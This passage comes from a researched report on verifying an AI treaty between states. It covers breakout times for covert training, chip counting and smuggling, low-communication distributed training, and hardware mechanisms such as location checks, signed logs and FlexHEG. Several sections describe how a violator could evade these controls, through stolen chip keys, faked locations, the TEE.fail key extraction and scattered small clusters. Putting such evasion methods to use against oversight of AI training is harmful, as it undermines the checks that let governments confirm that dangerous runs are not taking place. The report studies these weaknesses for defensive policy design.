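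This estimate differs from the table above because the table gives the time for a single run of a fixed size, whereas the AI Futures Project estimates the time for an entire research programme, with all its experiments, on around 1% of the world's AI computing power. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader cites the group's median estimate of the hidden stock, before allowing for detection, as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in two days. Because a covert project can copy published algorithms but not chips, the plan deliberately holds back algorithmic progress and lets permitted AI improve mainly through more computing power.

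The estimate of a decade therefore depends on those restrictions working and on when the treaty starts. In the scenario, the treaty starts a year before AI can automate coding, and the group thinks the risk from covert projects then looks manageable. It would worry much more about them if the treaty started after AI could automate coding. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The estimate is probably best read as showing that, under assumptions that favour the treaty, a small hidden project could be slow.

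Gan reaches much shorter times by asking a different question. The follower in his model has its whole national programme available, not a hidden 1%, and only needs to catch up with a leader that has stopped. It begins six months behind. One might expect it to catch up in six months, but most of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If research speed stays constant, the catch-up time is:

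T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

G is the capability gap, δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research. If copying supplies about 80% of the follower's initial progress, T is twice the lead, or 12 months. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up, also gives 12 months at the start of the pause.

Breakout time shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply, because both keep installing chips and a country that starts cheating later has more computing power to do it with. After 12 months of compliance the follower would need 8.6 months to catch up, and after 24 months only 5.7. A treaty that promised to detect cheating within ten months would therefore be adequate when signed but too slow a year later. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months even if it cheated from the start.

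A shorter window also makes deterrence more expensive. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of catching the follower within the window is enough to make cheating unattractive. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed to keep that chance constant, and after month 18.9 the monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Even with a 32% chance of detection, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that chance of success to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring from the start, far more than the countries in his example would pay for. People who think one successful violation could end in human extinction have reason to want the stricter standard.

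Gan describes his numbers as illustrative, not as estimates of any real country. He takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments, so his results do not independently confirm the group's work. The direction of the effect seems more reliable than the dates. A pause that lets chips accumulate gives each side less time to react, however far apart the two countries' models are.

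### Is breakout too fast for any treaty?

These figures give sceptics a strong argument. A treaty that preserves existing AI services has to leave large numbers of chips running. A government with 100,000 of them could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in seven hours and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. The complaints procedure alone takes almost a week, and American officials wanted a year to deal with Iran. Even perfect detection would not help against an open breakout, because everyone would already know about it. *Additional research for Plan A* reports a criticism from Tom Davidson, who calls the chips that such a plan accumulates "dry tinder" because developers could quickly redirect them to the research the treaty had held back if the rules collapsed.

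The sceptic's argument is good if the decisive capability requires about 10²⁶ FLOP. If it requires about 10²⁸, the same 100,000 chips would need eight years, though a government that seized a million declared chips would need only about 290 days. Nobody knows the actual requirement, so both the sceptic and anyone who says there is plenty of time have to assume one. Supporters of a treaty have proposed several ways to lengthen breakout time or reduce how much is needed.

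Destroying chips is most effective against an open breakout. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's scenario, a critic of Plan A proposed dismantling the chip factories and a large share of existing chips. He estimated that the world would then need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier models again. A member of the project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock would matter more in a world with few other chips. He imagined a covert project with 100,000 chips that by 2040 was a few years from automating AI research. The critic answered that chips probably wear out after about five years of use, and that spies would more likely than not find the project. Destroying chips would also limit how countries could respond to a breakout. In Gan's model, the other country responds by restarting its own development, which it cannot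 do without chips.

Centralising chips in a few monitored sites costs less and makes secret use harder, but it does little against an open breakout unless the sites are where other governments could shut them down.

Lower thresholds give more warning time, provided someone notices when a violator crosses them. If the danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP and the limit is 10²⁴, a violator with 10,000 chips crosses the limit on day three and needs more than nine additional months to reach the dangerous level. If the danger begins at 10²⁵, the warning time shrinks to 26 days.

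Research restrictions are meant to keep that margin from shrinking. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a 290-day breakout time would fall to about 36 days after three years, even with no new chips. The critic of Plan A doubts that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two, because they would struggle to recognise an important advance and act on it before other companies copied it. He is more confident that they could control factories and chips. If he is right, research limits would only delay the problem.

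The remaining option is to respond faster. In Gan's example, a country that needs one month to restart after detecting a violation can sustain the agreement until month 14.8 instead of 18.9, and one that needs two months can sustain it only until month 10.9. Each month of delay therefore shortens the agreement by about four months. Governments could reduce this delay by agreeing in advance what evidence would trigger which response, including sabotage as a last resort. They could also keep chips out of places where sabotage would be difficult. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility of an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines.

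## Whether states can find and count each other's AI chips

Estimating breakout time requires an accurate count of a state's chips. If American officials believed that China had 10,000 chips outside the treaty's register and the real number was 100,000, a forbidden run could finish in a tenth of the time they expected. The visibility assumption holds only if states can count a rival's chips fairly accurately, even when the rival doesn't want them to. The evidence that they can is good for very large sites but much weaker for the small clusters that the draft treaties also cover.

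### Why AI chips look countable

Only a few companies can supply what is needed to make advanced AI chips. Besides the designers and factories described earlier, a modern AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory packaged next to the processor, which comes mostly from three companies. Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a chip's 8-bit speed. Google has about 5 million, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of around 20 million.

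The chips are also concentrated in the two countries that matter most to the treaty drafters. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. A treaty between the two would therefore start with most of the world's chips on its members' territory. Large collections of chips need a lot of electricity and cooling, which are hard to hide from satellites.

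### Counting from the factory to the data centre

The most thorough method is to start at the factory and keep accounts:

missing chips = chips produced − chips at declared sites − chips known to be in transit or destroyed

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors locate each chip once, ideally as it leaves the factory, and then make sure it stays under watch. They prefer this to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to detect and can split a training run between them. American law already contains a small part of such a system. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control agency, set extra due diligence procedures for chip factories and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. These procedures help a factory check who its customers are, but they don't track the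 chip afterwards.

Even an accurate count of a factory's output may not reveal who ends up with the chips. According to a forum discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, Huawei obtained the processors for its Ascend 910C chip from TSMC through intermediaries, although TSMC's policy was not to sell to Huawei. The post says Huawei had enough parts for 1.1 million chips. TSMC's records would still have accounted for every processor, each sold to an apparently legitimate buyer.

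Customs records can reveal a gap further along the supply chain. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the mismatch as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It is much harder to trace individual shipments and find out where the chips went. C4ADS, an American non-profit, searched trade data and identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips worth about $13.4 million, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*.

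Under the second method, declaration, each government would list its clusters, and the others would compare the list with factory, customs and electricity records. Some of these records are only now being created. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

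Even an honest declaration can leave out chips that the government doesn't know about. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, gives an example from Chinese financing filings. According to the filings, Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, was renting banned Nvidia servers from a drone distributor, which had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings. If they are right, a Chinese government that sincerely wanted to declare every cluster would have to check companies with no obvious connection to AI.

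Honest bookkeeping errors can also be large. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded a correction of around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Epoch AI's world total, because the organization had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from another category. The correction is larger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

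Inspectors can check a declaration by going to the site and counting. The best recent test is Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents chips to Chinese customers. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. Grunewald reports that Nvidia found about 86,000 of them when it checked in late 2025 at the US government's request. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many were there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Months after this audit of a single company by its own supplier, outsiders still could not tell whether about 50,000 chips were missing.

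A count also fails if inspectors are looking at the wrong equipment. American prosecutors allege that defendants connected with the server maker Supermicro deceived auditors about which servers they were inspecting. Inspectors therefore have to identify each chip as well as count them, and location verification built into chips might eventually make this easier. A simple check on electricity might also have raised suspicion in the Supermicro case. Grunewald notes that a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers, which would need over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts.

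National technical means, which are ways of observing a state without its consent, can find sites that a government has not declared. Chips turn almost all of their electricity into heat, so an analyst can estimate a site's power from the cooling equipment in satellite images, then divide by the power each chip needs to estimate the number of chips. Using this method along with company disclosures and data on chip supply and efficiency, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Intelligence agencies with better satellites and intercepted communications should be able to do at least as well. However, Horinger is an easy case because Huawei has not tried to hide it.

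The method becomes less reliable as sites shrink. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs roughly 1.5 megawatts, about as much as a thousand American homes, and could fit inside an existing industrial building. Intelligence agencies have missed far larger sites, including some of Iraq's undeclared nuclear facilities before 1991. Computer networks can also provide evidence of chips, but it is often incomplete. Lava, an Israeli security company, detected 32 banned Nvidia chips on the network of the state-owned company China Telecom but could not say where they physically were, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

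### How many chips have already gone missing

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and these export controls are the closest thing to a test of chip tracking between rivals. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

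Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first added up alleged diversions from indictments and news reports, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for allegations that might be false, chips that might never have reached China, and smuggling that nobody had noticed gave a median estimate of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the volume each handled, which gave about 700,000. The weakest input is the share of diverted chips that investigators detect. Epoch AI uses a central value of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

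ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, had earlier estimated 452,000, with a range from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Both estimates borrowed from a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips by counting only the power rating of the chips themselves. If the 1.5 gigawatts includes the rest of the servers and their cooling, the number of chips would be much lower.

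Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says that diversion in recent court cases was less than half of one percent. Court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors found and could charge, so this figure is compatible with Epoch AI's. Three percent of the world's chips would also be a large number for a treaty.

This record is an imperfect test of a treaty. Selling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so Chinese authorities had little reason to stop the trade, and no inspectors had a right to visit the buyers. Many of the chips are probably used for ordinary commercial work in data centres that the Chinese government could identify if it wanted to. An amnesty for owners who declared their chips might get a large share registered. A government that wants to cheat is a harder problem, because it could use the same smuggling networks to acquire chips that don't appear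 in its own purchase records.

Chips sold legally before a register opens create the same gap on a larger scale. Roughly one million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, mostly versions that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. No international register recorded where they went. The computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, chips made before the register opened would make up about 40% of the world's total computing power after one year and 16% after two. But a treaty that slowed chip production would slow this decline, so governments would gain a lot by starting the register before they agreed on limits.

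### China's own factories

A register based on Nvidia and TSMC would leave out the chips that China makes itself, which are still a small part of world production. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. One B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so Huawei's output would equal roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100s.

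Memory seems to be the main constraint on China's production of AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei in 2026, but that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese memory production grows. Inspectors in China would therefore learn more from counting memory stacks than from counting processors, at least for the next few years.

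These numbers are reassuring to someone who worries about China overtaking the United States, but much less so to a treaty verifier. If 1% of the lowest estimate for 2026 went missing as it left the factory, the missing chips would equal about 1,550 H100s and could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three weeks. Foreign agencies are unlikely to notice a loss that small when outside estimates of Huawei's total differ by more than a factor of two. Verifying Chinese production would require inspectors inside the factories, and China would presumably ask for the same access to factories that supply the United States.

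Official data would not fill the gap. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their figures for Chinese computing as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque. ChinaTalk published two estimates of the total, including rented chips. The first counts chips and arrives at around 2.7 million H100-equivalents, while the second estimates how much computing China's AI companies need and arrives at around 2.8 million. The second is only a weak check on the first, as the second article in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* acknowledges. It appeared a day later, and its author calls the method less precise and partly guesswork.

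### Chips rented in other countries

A country can also use chips that never cross its border. When the United States restricted sales to China, data centres in South-East Asia bought the chips and rented them to Chinese companies, which was generally legal. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Inspectors can find a Malaysian data centre by satellite and count its imported chips from customs records, but they can't tell from either that a Chinese company is renting them.

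On 16 November 2026 the US government released a rule against this practice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send restricted chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to a company based in China or another restricted country. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this last requirement but must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

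The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. This equals about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres. The limit is strict for export control but would be loose for the treaty drafted by MIRI, because at the speeds used for the breakout estimates, a customer renting just under 750 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days without triggering the licence requirement.

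The rule may help verification most by requiring chip suppliers to find out who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers, which satellites cannot show. Its legal basis is open to dispute, however. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a new law to give it that power. The records would also belong to only one side. In the same month, the United States and nine partners agreed to work together against the smuggling of AI technology, and VOA (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesperson responded by criticising closed, exclusive groupings. A treaty register built on these records would need China to trust them and contribute to them, even though its rivals began collecting them to restrict China.

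### Training across scattered sites

The argument so far depends on a violator wanting many chips in one place. In ordinary training, each chip works on part of the data and then exchanges its proposed adjustments to the weights with the other chips, often every few seconds. This requires extremely fast connections, which is why developers build huge data centres.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a training method called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication". Each site separately trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The sites then share their total changes, combine them into one update, and resume training from the same updated weights. In the original experiments, with small language models and eight groups of chips, this cut communication about 500-fold and worked about as well as ordinary training.

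The saving makes ordinary internet links usable. At 8 bits per weight, the changes to a model with 70 billion weights take up 70 gigabytes, which can be sent in a little over nine minutes at one gigabit per second. That delay would be tolerable once every hour or two, though it would make training impractical if it followed every step.

Developers have since trained much larger models this way. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight for each token, a fragment of text used as training data. INTELLECT-1, which the company Prime Intellect trained across three continents in 2024, had 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, had 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using nearly 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It is probably the largest well-documented run over the open internet, though developers may have completed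 larger ones since. Frontier runs had already passed 10²⁶ FLOP by most outside estimates, at least 200 times as much. But Covenant-72B still used about half the compute at which the treaty would prohibit training, and well over the 10²² FLOP at which developers would need approval.

Spreading a training run across several sites removes the need for a large building, though the run needs no fewer chips in total and usually wastes some of their time. Five clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape monitoring under MIRI's draft, could together perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about a year if they lost no efficiency. The draft would count them as one cluster because they were working on the same job, but inspectors would first have to know that the job existed.

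Baker and colleagues accept a similar limit on their proposal, which covers only large-scale computing. They list ruling out "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" as a separate task that states must complete. Network taps and power meters work only on chips that inspectors have already found. If developers could train dangerous models on enough small, scattered clusters, the chip-based layers would not detect the training, and verification would depend on information from people.

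### How large an untracked stock a treaty could tolerate

Supporters of a treaty can answer that somebody has to buy the chips, install them, pay for the electricity and write the training code, and any of these people could report it. A hidden stock of 8,000 chips divided into clusters of 16 would need 500 locations and probably hundreds of people. This safeguard is weaker for five clusters in a loyal government laboratory, where a dozen people might be enough. Custody records, which show who held each chip and when, can also help expose secret purchases. Epoch AI observes that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. But a record is of limited use if it exposes the purchase only after the training run has finished.

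The other reply is that verifiers don't have to find every chip. The tolerable number depends on how much computing must stay out of a violator's reach and how long a hidden project could run before someone discovered it:

tolerable stock = FLOP to keep out of reach ÷ (useful speed of one chip × time undiscovered)

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² in a year.

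| FLOP to keep out of reach | Tolerable H100s if undiscovered for one year | If undiscovered for three years | One-year figure as share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 26 | 0.0004% |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 260 | 0.004% |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 2,600 | 0.04% |
| 10²⁸ | 800,000 | 260,000 | 4% |

No plausible system of foreign observation could leave only 80 of the world's H100-equivalents untracked, so the 10²⁴ limit would depend on domestic enforcement. If danger begins at 10²⁶, the parties could tolerate losing track of several thousand chips. That accuracy seems achievable with factory accounts and inspections, but it is far beyond what export controls have managed. If danger begins at 10²⁸, even the 98.5% success rate that the AI Futures Project expects might be enough for a while, because the untracked chips, about 300,000 of today's, would need two to three years to do that much computing.

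Better algorithms would shrink these allowances, just as they shorten breakout time. With the yearly halving used in that example, an allowance of 8,000 chips would fall to 1,000 after three years.

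## Verification built into chips

Counting chips would be easier if each chip could provide proof of its location and past use. Engineers have proposed several "hardware-enabled mechanisms", which are functions built into an AI chip or attached to it that would report or limit its use.

Most designs for verification built into chips rely on digital signatures. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret number, its private key, which the chip uses to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check that a message came from that chip and that nobody altered it. But if someone extracts the private key, an ordinary computer can sign messages that appear to come from that chip.

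### Location checks from signal delay

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly must be nearby. Brass and Aarne (2024), in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, argued that software alone could locate AI chips this way fairly cheaply. A later, unsigned document with the same title sets out the procedure. The organisers rent servers at known places, called landmarks, and measure how long messages take to travel between them. The chip connects to a landmark and proves its identity with its key. Several landmarks then send it short messages, typically 20 each, and time the replies. Each landmark uses only the fastest reply it receives, because busy networks can only slow a message. These times give the chip's distance from each landmark, and combining the distances narrows its position to a region. The organisers repeat the test over hours or days before accusing anyone.

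The strict limit on distance is:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. Suppose a buyer says a chip is in southern Malaysia, and a landmark server in Singapore gets the chip's reply after 5 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 750 km away, since the signal had to go there and back. It can't be in China, because the Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, even over a perfectly straight link.

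A slower reply gives a less precise location. A reply that takes 25 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 3,750 km, a range that includes both Malaysia and much of southern China, and the delay might only mean that the message took a roundabout route. Smugglers can add delay by rerouting traffic, but this only makes the chip's location ambiguous and may draw attention to it. The time the chip takes to sign its reply also counts, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the possible distance.

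Estimates based on typical network speeds are more precise than this limit, though less certain. The unsigned document cites tests with a median error under 100 km. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). GPS would be more precise, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that GPS signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data centre walls.

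An accuracy of 20 miles is good enough for export controls, which mainly depend on what country a chip is in. A treaty with China would need more precision, because an American verifier who learned that a chip was somewhere in greater Shanghai still couldn't tell whether it was in a declared data centre or a secret one across town. China's internet filtering and network layout may make estimates there even less accurate. The method also doesn't show who is using a chip, and it can't locate a disconnected chip. A treaty could make prolonged silence a violation, but broken and retired chips also go silent, so inspectors would have to examine them.

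The most serious attack is to steal the chip's key. A state that extracted it could use an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer the landmarks while the chip worked in China. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that software checks are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large smugglers, who would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. This argument is less reassuring when a government is the one cheating.

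Most AI chips also depend on a separate general-purpose processor for the exchange with the landmarks, which gives an attacker another target. In October 2025, academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a device costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD machines. The device attaches to a server's memory, so the attack requires physical access, which a state always has in its own data centres.

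### Usage logs and expiring licences

A signed usage log is meant to show what a chip computed. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot lets it load only software with an approved signature. That software regularly records a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the program and the model's weights. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, but nobody can work out the weights from it. Each entry also contains the fingerprint of the previous one, so if someone deletes or alters an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. The operator later declares its jobs, and a computer trusted by both sides checks whether they match the log.

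If the key and the software are sound, the log proves that a particular chip held particular data at a particular time, but not that the job was harmless. Like an inspection, the log must also cover nearly all of a site's activity, since a forbidden run could fit into a small gap. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, which is how to verify what program a chip ran when its operator has deliberately obscured the code.

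An expiring licence could stop a violation, whereas a log can only reveal one. The chip would run at full speed only while it held a signed licence, valid for that chip and for a limited time or number of operations. Without a renewal it would slow down or stop, so a smuggled chip would eventually become useless.

How much computing someone can do with diverted chips depends on how long each licence lasts. According to the earlier breakout estimates, 1,000 H100s need 29 days for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If someone diverted them just after a 30-day renewal, they could finish the run before the licences expired. With weekly licences, they could complete about a quarter of it. A valid licence shows that the issuer allowed the chip to operate, but not what the chip computed.

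### Limits on connections between chips

Verifiers could also restrict training without seeing anyone's code. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A group generating 100,000 tokens a second for users, at four bytes each, would need a connection carrying only 0.4 megabytes a second. Training a model across several groups would require them to exchange weight changes, and over the same connection one exchange for a model with 70 billion weights would take about two days.

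A verified limit of this kind would show that the groups weren't training a large model together by ordinary methods, but it wouldn't rule out training within a single group. Running at 40% of their top speed, 128 H100s would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under eight months but would need about 62 years to reach 10²⁶. The limit would therefore suit a treaty concerned with very large runs better than it suits MIRI's draft. Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo, combined with better compression of the weight changes, would weaken the limit further.

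Developers have already adapted to a much looser limit. In 2022, American export rules restricted how fast exported chips could exchange data, so Nvidia made the H800 for China, with less than half the H100's connection speed. DeepSeek reorganised its training to work with the slower connections and trained DeepSeek-V3 on about 2,000 of these chips.

### FlexHEG

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), which Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024, would combine several of these functions. A secure processor would sit next to the AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. In one version, opening the enclosure would destroy the chip. The parties would agree on a rule, such as a limit on training FLOP, and load it onto the processor as software that both have signed. The processor might then save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. If the chip broke the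 rule, the processor could disconnect it from other chips.

Unlike a fixed limit, a programmable device would let the parties load a new rule without replacing the hardware, which matters because a treaty's thresholds may have to fall as algorithms improve. A working device would prove that its chip had followed the rule, but not that the rule covered everything dangerous or that every chip had a device. It would also have to resist tampering by government engineers, who could take apart as many units as they needed to learn how to defeat one.

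### Readiness in late 2026

| Mechanism | Stage | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Product; legal requirement pending in the United States | Keys that are safe from a state; enough precision to identify a site |
| Signed usage logs | Concept, though secure boot and similar features are already products | A reliable way to match logs to declared jobs |
| Expiring licences | Concept | A tamper-resistant meter; an issuer both sides accept |
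| Connection limits | Concept that needs only minor changes to existing technology | A trial under inspection in a working data centre |
| FlexHEG | Concept or early prototype | A device that survives sustained attack |

Location checks are the most developed form of verification built into chips. Google tracks its own AI chips for security, according to two people cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. The Center for AI Safety, which supports making location checks a legal requirement, says that prototypes work on H100s. In late 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described optional Nvidia software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, has been generally available since May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet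 Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use the Fleet Intelligence software. It gave no start date and didn't say what would happen to companies that refused. Voltgrid News reports that, by Nvidia's count, the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all of them were B300s, they would provide only about 1% of the world's AI computing power. The software also runs on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but it can cryptographically confirm a chip's identity only on Nvidia's two newest generations.

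The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law, though it had not by early December.

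The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad, though the mechanism wouldn't necessarily be inside the chip. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would accept periodic on-site audits instead and give the department a year to impose the requirement. Industry objections may have encouraged this flexibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could comply (Infobae, *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus*, 2026), but Nvidia hasn't confirmed this. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to check their licence before going online.

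The Act applies only to chips sent abroad, which is its biggest gap for the purposes of a treaty. It wouldn't require any mechanism on chips in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

### Why a chip from one side is suspect to the other

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden means of access) in its H20, a weakened chip that the US government had just decided to let Nvidia sell to China again. The regulator named no specific flaw. It cited American politicians' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and claims that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

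China also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases of Nvidia chips, since it wanted its companies to buy from Huawei, so the episode is weak evidence that Chinese officials believed the accusation. It gives much stronger support to the idea that such an accusation is hard to disprove. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and its maker can't easily show that none of them has a hidden purpose.

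A government running the chips under a treaty would worry that they might leak a model's weights or shut down in a crisis, while the government checking them would worry that they might omit a training run from the log. China and the United States would each distrust a mechanism designed by the other's chipmakers, such as Nvidia or Huawei.

One proposed answer is to publish the designs. Baker and colleagues call for open-source, heavily vetted security hardware that experts from both countries could examine. Someone would still have to check that the factory had followed the design, and matching a scan of a finished chip to its design is another problem that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved. If such matching worked, inspectors could scan a random sample. A sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip if 1% of the chips were altered. Even ten altered chips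 might be enough to steal a model, though they would be too few to train a forbidden one. If only ten chips in a batch of a million were altered, inspectors would have to scan about 260,000 for the same chance of finding one.

Joint manufacture would move the scrutiny to the factory. Neither government is likely to let the other's engineers supervise production of its best AI chips. A small security processor is a more realistic candidate because it is simpler and older factories can make it. The two governments could make one together, or each could supply its own and require signatures from both processors.

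However, someone must decide which actions need two signatures. If both governments have to sign every licence renewal, either can shut down the other's data centres by refusing. A violator can also protect itself if its agreement is needed to shut down a chip. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action, which reduces the risk of abuse but may give the accused a veto, much as MIRI's draft does for inspections.

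The third answer is to put the mechanism outside the AI chip. Governments could attach network taps or FlexHEG devices to chips that neither side trusts, and would then need to trust only the smaller device. Sensors that measure power use follow the same principle. Baker and colleagues think some versions could be fitted to existing chips. They expect features inside chips to eventually have the smallest margins of error, so external devices may be less accurate but available sooner.

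### How long replacement would take

New hardware doesn't change the chips already in use. Suppose every chip made after a certain date carries a mechanism, total computing power multiplies by g each year, and owners retire a share r of the old chips each year. After t years, the share of computing power without the mechanism is:

share without = ((1 − r) ÷ g)ᵗ

If recent growth continues, g is about 2.5. Retiring 20% of old chips a year is a reasonable assumption if chips last roughly five years. The table also includes slower growth rates because a treaty would probably restrict chip production.

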